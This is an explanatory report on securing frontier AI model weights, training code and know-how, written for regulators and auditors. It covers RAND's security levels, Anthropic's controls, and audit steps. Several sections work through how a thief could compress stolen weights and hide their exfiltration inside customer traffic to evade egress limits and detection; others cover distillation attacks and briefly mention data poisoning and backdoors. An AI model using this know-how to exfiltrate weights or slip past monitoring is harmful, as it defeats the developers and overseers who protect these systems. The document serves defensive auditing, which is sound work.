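# Securing frontier AI weights, code and training data, and why regulators struggle to audit it

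## What must be protected, and against whom

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the material used to make them, from people who want to steal or corrupt them. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the state of the art. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each holds three kinds of asset worth attacking. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A company needs the code, along with its staff's know-how, to build the next model. The training data determines much of what a model learns.

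An official at a regulator with legal powers or an auditor from outside government has to judge whether a developer guards these assets well enough. The examiner starts by finding out where the assets are and who might target them, and by deciding how much protection is enough.

### One model, from raw text to paying customers

To build a model, a developer first collects data by scraping public web pages and buying collections from commercial aggregators, then filters it and stores it close to the machines that will do the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, mentions a rumour that the training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, came to more than 10 terabytes. Much of this kind of data is not secret, since anyone can scrape the same pages.

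Training happens in a data centre, on thousands of specialised chips. The training code feeds data through the model in batches and adjusts the weights a little after each one. Every so often the software saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Valuable copies of the weights therefore exist long before there is a product.

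Researchers then fine-tune a checkpoint by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and on ratings of its answers. Contractors at outside firms supply many of those ratings. Other teams test the model's abilities and dangers. This work creates more copies of the weights and requires giving people and software access to them. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops as late as May 2025.

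Deployment is the last stage. The developer copies the weights to serving machines, often in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and customers send requests through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers without giving them the model. Staff use the same weights internally, and so do AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. Some customers run a copy on their own premises. RAND lists five environments in which weights need guarding: training, research, internal deployment, the public API and on-premises deployment. The model's architecture, its basic design, must also be present wherever the weights run. It is much smaller than the weights, small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it.

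### Theft, tampering and the copy that stays stolen

Copying one of these assets breaches its confidentiality, while altering it breaches its integrity, even if nothing is taken. An attacker could plant documents in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants (data poisoning), or give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Defences against theft and sabotage overlap only partly. A cap on how much data may leave a network greatly hinders a thief who has to move terabytes, but it doesn't stop a saboteur from bringing in one small file. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the highest level of protection, thinks sabotage would matter even if a rival country had caught up and had little left to steal. Covert damage that takes effect gradually is hard to detect and can set a developer back substantially.

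Theft of weights is permanent, whereas stolen API access can be revoked. In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, recounted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken any weights. Had the contractors copied the weights, there would have been no key to cancel. A copy on someone else's machine keeps working, and its holder can make more copies and, as Thiergart points out, strip out the safety training.

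Stealing a model is financially attractive because models cost far more to train than to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the amount spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only chips to run them on and the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

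Commercial security teams seldom plan for a high-priority operation by a foreign state, and general security frameworks leave each organisation to decide how much protection it needs. RAND considers that discretion reasonable where a company mostly bears its own losses, but much less so where a stolen model could endanger the public. A commercial model also has to be online nearly all the time, so its owner can't protect it by storing it offline. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

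### RAND's two scales

RAND developed two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defences. The team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists from industry and senior staff at frontier developers. It used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. The team included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

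The team sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes all the abilities of the ones below it. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector would be for each category. The team also defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should hold against attackers in the corresponding category. It generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

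Each level keeps all the requirements of the ones before it. The right-hand column gives a single example out of many.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | One requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers (OC1) | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
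| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority (OC5) | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

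Even these one-line examples are specific enough to rule out some practices. A developer that keeps weights on a researcher's laptop misses a requirement at SL2, whatever other security it has bought.

The levels are based on expert judgements about attackers, not on tests that counted break-ins at a real SL3 system. The scores describe attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, plus any specific defence that a given vector has to overcome. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" and not a mathematical average. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, so they knew the systems well but also had a stake in how demanding the benchmarks would be.

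The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. RAND writes that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and a later SL5 Standard is an attempt to specify what it would take.

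A score also refers to a single operation. Suppose an attack has one chance in twenty of working. The chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but doesn't give this calculation. The effect matters most at OC4, where the leading states can mount more than 100 operations a year, though not all against one company.

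RAND also limited the study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left out the integrity of the model, so a developer could reach SL4 in good faith and still train on poisoned data. It left out the secrecy of code and data too, though a 2026 RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but people still use them to grade companies.

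### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. In a report carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not independently verify this, and did not identify who made the assessments or which systems they covered. RAND did not necessarily make them, even though they use its scale.

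Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Free Press Journal, 2026). She said that was well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state like China.

The Free Press Journal took the rating to mean that existing safeguards may hold against cybercriminals but could fail against states. RAND's definitions imply less protection, because SL3 is the level at which a system should stop crime syndicates and insiders who misuse their legitimate access. A company just below SL3 has fully met only SL2, whose threat model excludes insiders. A developer that lacks two or three of the SL3 measures is still probably much safer than one that has only completed SL2, and RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal by other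 means. An examiner therefore learns little from "just below SL3" without a list of what is missing.

The rating fits an older estimate from May 2025, when Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. This was her own impression, since no company states its level publicly. Two impressions a year and a half apart are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest rapid improvement.

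Both companies responded, and neither disputed the rating in the accounts other outlets published. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli account in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US") has no reply from OpenAI but includes more from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. These steps are expensive for a company in a race, but an examiner would still have to find out what they achieved.

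An earlier Financial Times report, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, gives some detail on OpenAI's layers of security. People at the company said that it kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet and other networks, and that, to protect weights, it let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. These measures are sensible and match parts of RAND's benchmarks, but this account of them comes from the company's own people.

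Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, includes an appendix on which attackers its weight protections are meant to stop. A security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes these protections as part of Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. They are aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together novel zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. Its admission about itself is credible because it runs against the company's interest, but its claim about competitors is less so because Anthropic presumably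 cannot inspect their systems.

When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 measures, it already described them as protection against non-state attackers. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, which disputes whether the company met an earlier version of its policy, quotes a passage from that version that set the limits in more detail. It covered attacks by internal employees, and even by state programmes that use known techniques against many targets, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Under that wording, the policy would normally cover theft by a resentful employee but not theft by the same employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The two cases may look identical from the outside until it is too late to stop the theft, so an examiner should ask which controls would treat them differently.

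The August report lists ten controls over weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hardware security keys. Anthropic attached caveats to at least six of the ten, but redacted them in the public version without showing which controls they concern. The redactions are defensible because a list of known gaps would help an attacker, but outsiders need the unredacted text to judge how well the company protects its weights.

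Anthropic also expects the job to get harder, for three reasons. First, its attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in) grows as it rents computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. Second, attackers gain from better AI models faster than defences mature. Third, as developers tighten customer checks and make it harder to train a rival model on another model's outputs (distillation), the legitimate routes to a model's abilities close, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

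### The record of known thefts

The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of scientists, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. As ynet notes, the Financial Times story a year later also contains no evidence of a successful theft by Chinese hackers from either company.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The first is a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and the second is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both seem to have leaked through people who had received them legitimately, without a break-in. Whether they contradict the Safety Report therefore depends on how one defines theft, though a regulator worried about insiders would count them either way.

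Such a short list should give an examiner very little comfort, because a thief who steals weights copies them and leaves the originals in place. The most capable intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that does find a theft also has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

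The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. As a hypothetical example, an examiner might think there is a 30 per cent chance that someone has stolen a given developer's weights, and that the public would hear of one such theft in ten. Learning that no theft has come to light would lower the examiner's estimate only to about 28 per cent. The lack of reports would be reassuring only if the examiner had good reason to believe that a theft would be noticed and disclosed.

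Data on attempted thefts would help with that. On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to five AI companies to ask for such data. A letter from a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, and no company appears to have published one. Even full answers would need careful interpretation, because a developer that reports few attempts may have attracted few attackers or may have failed to notice them.

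## Checking that model weights cannot be copied out

An examiner can't establish from the public record whether anyone has stolen a developer's weights, so they have to judge how hard a theft would be. Weights are files, and most of the controls that protect them come from ordinary computer security. An attacker can instead target the machines and people that run each control. For example, an administrator who can switch off a control may be as useful to a thief as the password to the file.

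Anthropic has described its controls in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, its February 2026 Risk Report and a public roadmap, which it updated on 19 October 2026. An examiner can use these documents to decide what to ask for, but they are the company's own accounts and don't prove that the controls work.

### Finding every copy

To protect a model's weights, a developer has to know where every copy is. Anthropic's February Risk Report gives an idea of how many places that can involve. The company offered Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, directly and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure. Versions for national security work ran in two classified Amazon clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used them. Anthropic also had customised models and models that only its staff used. The report lists 19 Claude models going back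 to the first, and some of the older ones still needed ASL-3 protection. Each place can hold a model on many machines, and backups and old training checkpoints add more copies.

The examiner should ask for an inventory that gives every copy's location, format, owner, and dates of creation and deletion. Someone should then run a new search of the storage systems and compare the results with the inventory, looking above all for copies it leaves out. Anthropic says its cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, and the search would test that claim. The inventory would show a thief where to find the least protected copy, so the examiner may do better to read the inventory on the developer's premises than to take it away.

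Some of the machines belong to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and it includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon in that group. All three companies run clouds that serve Claude. Anthropic says in its 2025 report that it requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders. A regulator would want evidence of this from the cloud companies themselves, because Anthropic probably sees only part of what their engineers do.

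### Encryption and the keys

Encryption scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects the weights from a thief who steals a disk or a backup, or who breaks into the storage system but not the system that holds the keys. It doesn't help once an attacker controls the server that runs the model, because the chips normally need readable weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the attacker has already broken into a server and reached unencrypted weights.

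Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a machine processes it, is meant to close this gap. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts identified the work that AI security most needs. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. The paper lists both as things to build or adopt, so an examiner shouldn't assume that a developer already has them.

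Whoever controls the encryption keys can decrypt any encrypted copy of the weights. Developers can keep the keys on a separate server that releases them only to approved machines. That server then becomes a target, as does any administrator who can approve machines. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions encryption among its network security measures but doesn't explain who holds the keys.

An examiner could ask for the log of key requests and compare it with the list of machines meant to run the model. A request from a machine that nobody can account for needs an explanation. The examiner could also check who can change the rules for releasing keys, and whether staff at a cloud company can use the keys. A simple test is to withdraw the key to a spare copy of the weights and see whether the copy becomes unreadable. A server that has already loaded the weights may keep running, in which case the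 developer needs another way to stop it.

### Two people for every request

Anthropic requires any employee who wants access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says that by February 2026, people with privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour, and only approved company devices could connect to systems that hold weights. Those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

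Two-person approval covers people who ask for access. But serving software has to read the weights whenever a machine loads the model, and having an employee file a request each time would be impractical. An attacker who can alter that software may not need anyone's approval, so controls on code changes are part of protecting the weights. Anthropic's 2025 report describes extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and a required cryptographic signature on each change so that the company can tell who made it.

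The second person can also stop paying attention. If a log showed 400 requests in a row, each approved within a minute, an examiner would have good reason to doubt that anyone had read the justifications. The log should also show how often approvers refuse and whether the same two people always approve each other. In 2025 Anthropic was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An examiner should see a current list of exceptions, with the name of the person who accepted each one and the date it ends. The list should include any administrators of the approval system who can grant themselves access.

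Anthropic doesn't claim that this control would stop everyone who uses it. The ASL-3 threat model excludes sophisticated insiders, and the February report includes in that group anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

### Using the weights without holding them

Most employees need a model's answers but not its weights, so they can work through a hardened interface that accepts a limited set of requests and has no command for copying the weights. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account can then do only what the interface allows. RAND requires something like this at SL3.

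Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap targets, shows that in February 2026 the company considered a trial in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through APIs. By April it had chosen two other projects. Working only through APIs would be difficult in practice because researchers who study or change a model's internals need more than its answers, and every function added to the interface makes it harder to secure.

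The interface's code and the engineers who maintain it become new targets for attackers. The examiner should ask for a list of the operations the interface permits and a list of every person and program that still reads weights directly. If the second list hardly shrinks from one year to the next, staff are probably working around the interface.

Anthropic did choose two projects, one of which checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a working prototype on its production systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have since exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic designed the project to detect tampering, but it may also help against theft. Brown and colleagues cite separate work on combining this kind of verification with upload limits to make it harder to hide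 stolen data in a model's output.

### Limits on outgoing data

Egress limits, which cap outgoing data, work for model weights because weights run to terabytes, whereas a thief could send out stolen passwords in minutes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the aim as a limit so low that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the system.

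The basic calculation is short:

time = bits to be moved ÷ rate at which they can leave unnoticed

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief copying them out at 1 megabit a second, a rate chosen to avoid notice, would need about 185 days. If the defenders have a 2 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.98¹⁸⁵, or about 2 per cent. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts the time to about 12 days and raises that chance to about 79 per cent. The model size, copying rate and daily detection chance are illustrative.

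| How a trillion-parameter model is stored | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | Thief's chance of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 2% |
| 4 bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 39% |
| 1 bit per parameter (16-fold compression) | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 79% |
| 0.1 bit per parameter (160-fold, a projection) | 12.5 gigabytes | 28 hours | 98% |

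An examiner can also start from an acceptable risk and work out what security it requires. To limit the thief in the 16-fold case to a 10 per cent chance of success, the developer would have to cut the rate at which data can leave unnoticed to about a tenth of a megabit a second, or raise the daily chance of detection from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent.

The limit a developer sets on outgoing data differs from the rate a thief can use unnoticed, because the limit has to leave room for a popular service's legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume a text-only service with 100 million daily users, where a typical user receives about ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. That totals 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day, enough to carry the whole uncompressed trillion-parameter model in 16 hours. A limit set just above normal traffic would therefore give little protection unless the developer also knew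 that the data going out was what it should be.

An examiner can usefully compare the volume of data leaving by each route with the output that customers received and paid for. The examiner should also see the configured limit on every route, a record of changes to those limits, and the exceptions. At least one exception is likely to be large, because a developer that serves its model from several clouds has to send complete copies to them. An attacker who could use that route could exceed the ordinary limit. Attackers could also target the network equipment that enforces the limit, or anyone who can reconfigure it.

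In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and said it expected to reach sufficiently low rates over time. It had already benefited from having to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic's February 2026 report puts egress limits first among its ten controls, but claims only that they make theft slower and easier to detect, and gives no rate. The August report lists the limits again, and they may be among the six controls with redacted caveats. An examiner who wants to do the calculation for Claude would have to get the rate from Anthropic.

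The strictest limit is to disconnect the weights from all outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the prototype work left out the physical security that an isolated network would also need.

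### How small a stolen copy could be

Brown and colleagues developed a fuller version of the egress calculation, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. They assume that a thief has remote access to the weights on a server that answers customers, and must send them out over the network within traffic to customer accounts that the thief controls. The defenders inspect outgoing traffic and have a fixed chance each day of detecting the attack. If they detect it before the thief has the whole file, the theft fails.

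The time in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, E the bits sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of that traffic the thief can use. If p is the daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The paper defines c as the "multiplicative reduction" in size, but the formula works only if c is the fraction that remains. For 32-fold compression it must be 1/32, which is the value the paper uses. Anyone who entered 32 would conclude that compressing the weights makes them slower to steal.

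The paper assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at most 200,000 accounts, a usable share of at most a tenth, and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. With both maximum values, copying the weights out through a text-only service would take 6,000 days (more than 16 years) for the uncompressed model and about 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to about 118 days and less than 4 days. Adding half an hour of audio cuts the time for the uncompressed model to about 6 days.

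The kind of product a developer sells can matter more than how well a thief can compress the weights. One image a day increases the traffic 51-fold, which helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and sound, and limiting the traffic between them. An examiner should find out whether the developer measures its traffic limit around the weights or only at the outer edge of the data centre.

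The other half of the paper tests how far the weights can be compressed. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it after the theft. The researchers replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a much smaller set of patterns, then rebuilt the model and trained it a little more.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

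The MMLU score understates the damage, however. The model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, roughly as if it had to choose each token from 1.5 times as many likely candidates.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost much more accuracy even though it was compressed less. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.52 bits per parameter, and it still lost 5 points at about 3 bits. The researchers gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the small model received, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair.

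Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. In the several model families they measured, the compressed weights of larger models tended to stay closer to the originals. For Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the match remained good down to 0.1 bit per parameter, which is the source of the 160-fold figure. They did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models. A close numerical match makes it more likely that a thief could use the compressed weights, but it doesn't show that the model would still do useful work.

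These experiments are far from a realistic test on a frontier model. People want such models for long programming and research tasks, where small errors can build up, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of performance on those tasks. Developers also often serve models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Compressing those weights to about 1 bit per parameter makes the file only 8 or 4 times smaller, though the thief has the same amount of data to move whatever the original precision. The calculation also leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which someone might notice, and it assumes that a more active thief is no easier to detect.

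Sixteen-fold compression is still a sensible planning assumption, since a thief could spend far more on repair than these researchers did and would gain a great deal by succeeding. But a developer can test compression on its own model, so the examiner should ask for the size of the smallest copy the developer managed to repair and use that in the calculation instead.

### Resisting compression and tracing a stolen copy

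Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights. The first adds a penalty during training that makes the weights less alike and therefore harder to compress. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty made compression 3 to 10 per cent harder, a modest and noisy gain. If a 10 per cent gain made the compressed file 10 per cent larger, a theft that would have taken 12 days would take about 13.

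The second defence regularly changes the numbers in the weights without changing what the model does, so pieces of the file copied on different days don't fit together. But the researchers showed that an attacker could undo the changes for a single layer of a small model using few resources. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might delay a thief, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against a capable one.

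The researchers thought the most promising method was a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a particular copy. If that copy turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the mark to see which data centre or server it came from. In the experiment, adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers recovered it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

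The researchers did not test whether someone could remove the watermark deliberately. Even a thief who wasn't trying to remove it would alter the weights much more than their tests did by using the researchers' own compression method, since the repair step alone used about 800 times as much training. The watermark also can't prevent theft, and it is useful only if the developer obtains the stolen weights, which is unlikely if a foreign intelligence service keeps its copy on a private network.

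Watermarks that are easy to add are still worth having, especially where several cloud companies hold copies and might blame one another for a leak. Their value depends on a register that links each mark to an entry in the inventory. An attacker who could alter the register might shift suspicion to someone else, so the developer should not give the people who manage the copies access to it. An examiner could pick a few stored copies at random, have the developer read their marks and compare the results with the register.

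### Watching for a theft

Both detection rates in these calculations, 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent a day, are assumptions. Brown and colleagues chose the lower one because they expect a thief to limit activity to avoid notice. They think an inference server should be fairly easy to monitor, since it does one job in a predictable way, but its workload varies so much that an attack could go unnoticed.

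Anthropic collects security events in central logs, runs automated alerts and sets out decoys that an honest user would have no reason to touch. Under its current roadmap, it aims to have complete central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for threats. This implies that its records were incomplete in October 2026.

An intruder who takes over a monitoring system can suppress alerts or delete evidence, and may learn a lot about the rest of the network from the logs. Administrators of the weight servers should therefore be unable to edit those servers' logs. An examiner should ask to see alerts and what staff did about them, because an alert that nobody investigates does not make detection more likely.

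The developer can estimate that chance by hiring a team to move a large dummy file out of the protected network. For example, if defenders caught the team within ten days in three of ten exercises, the implied chance of detection would be about 3.5 per cent a day. Ten exercises are too few for a precise estimate, but they are better evidence than an assumed number.

### Copying a model through the paid interface

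Customers can copy some of what a model does without access to its weights, and occasionally they can recover some of the weights too. Brown and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues extracted the exact weights of a simple classifier through its API in 2016, and that Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a model in 2024. One layer is far from a working copy of a language model, but these results show that an interface can reveal more than its owner intended. An examiner should therefore ask what the interface returns besides the answer, and whether customers need that extra information.

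Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the bigger concern. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers legitimately use distillation to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. Someone copying a rival's model without permission uses the same technique but has to collect the outputs through customer accounts.

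A distillation attack requires very little data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology. If each transcript contains 5,000 words, at about 48 bits a word, 10,000 of them make 2.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 300 megabytes. That is less than a six-thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model in the egress example, and would pass through a limit of 1 megabit a second in 40 minutes. In practice, the transcripts wouldn't count as stolen data under the limit, because they are answers the developer meant to send.

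The student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it is unlikely to learn abilities that the copier never drew out of the teacher. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled this way typically perform significantly worse than the originals. The copier also has to supply and train the student model. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the original model's abilities, perhaps before its release. Even so, a developer that closes a copier's accounts can't take back the transcripts or the model trained on them.

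Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if someone then releases such a model openly. Anthropic competes with the companies that do this, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its claim about safeguards is still plausible, because the copier chooses which transcripts to train on and does not need to include refusals.

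Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reported that only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most powerful. It was a distillation case, which Anthropic called an "industrial-scale, covert campaign". One case is too few to show a pattern, but it makes sense that someone who wants to copy a model would choose the best one available.

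Anthropic's main technical defence is to hide some of the text that makes a transcript useful for training. Since Claude Opus 4, users have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning. For Fable 5, the company added a step in which a smaller model rewrites and shortens the passages Claude produces between uses of its tools. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company tested these measures by training other models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the benefit to the copier in coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed. A bug weakened the rewriting on one service for a few days after launch. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

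A regulator who inspected only the systems that store the weights would miss this. A customer could collect enough transcripts to train a rival model even if the inventory was complete, every key request was legitimate, every approval was properly considered and all outgoing traffic stayed within its limit. The teams that handle billing, customer identity and abuse are more likely to have the evidence.

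The contractors who obtained an API key in 2026 didn't access the weights either. The Next Web reported that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. To catch cases like these, an examiner should ask who holds each active key and which models it can access. The developer should also produce its records of suspected distillation, including how many transcripts the accounts collected before it closed them. Totals for individual accounts aren't enough, since 10,000 transcripts spread over 50 accounts come to only 200 each.

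## Checking code, know-how, and the people and AI agents with access

A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model, but would need the developer's methods to build the next one. These include how engineers clean data, design the network and divide training among thousands of chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these methods, or "algorithmic insights". The term covers ideas, the code that implements them and what staff know about them, but not weights, raw data or anything already public.

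### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect know-how. A 500-word description of a training technique comes to about 24,000 bits. At 1 megabit a second, the rate at which uncompressed weights would take 185 days to send, the description would take a fortieth of a second. A training program of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would take 16 seconds. Often the thief doesn't need the network, because a person can remember the idea or photograph a whiteboard. Experts who advised RAND said that even the attention mechanism, the design idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

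Unlike weights, which sit on servers, insights are found wherever people work. Researchers keep code on laptops, discuss results in chat, put diagrams in slides for management and leave half-finished experiments in old folders. A developer can reduce the number of these places, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation may be infeasible.

Stealing part of a training recipe can also be worthwhile, because a single technique may work in the thief's own model and in later ones, whereas half a weights file is close to useless. Workshop participants counted knowing what doesn't work as an insight, since it saves a rival the cost of trying it.

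The RAND report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of new methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. The real gain would probably be smaller, because rivals rediscover some methods within weeks and the thief would still need chips, data and capable engineers.

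### RAND's insight security levels

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts taking part in person and ten in writing. It also interviewed eight experts individually and searched the published literature. The team compared how feasible the experts thought each attack was with how well they expected defences to counter it, and used the gaps to adjust its draft levels.

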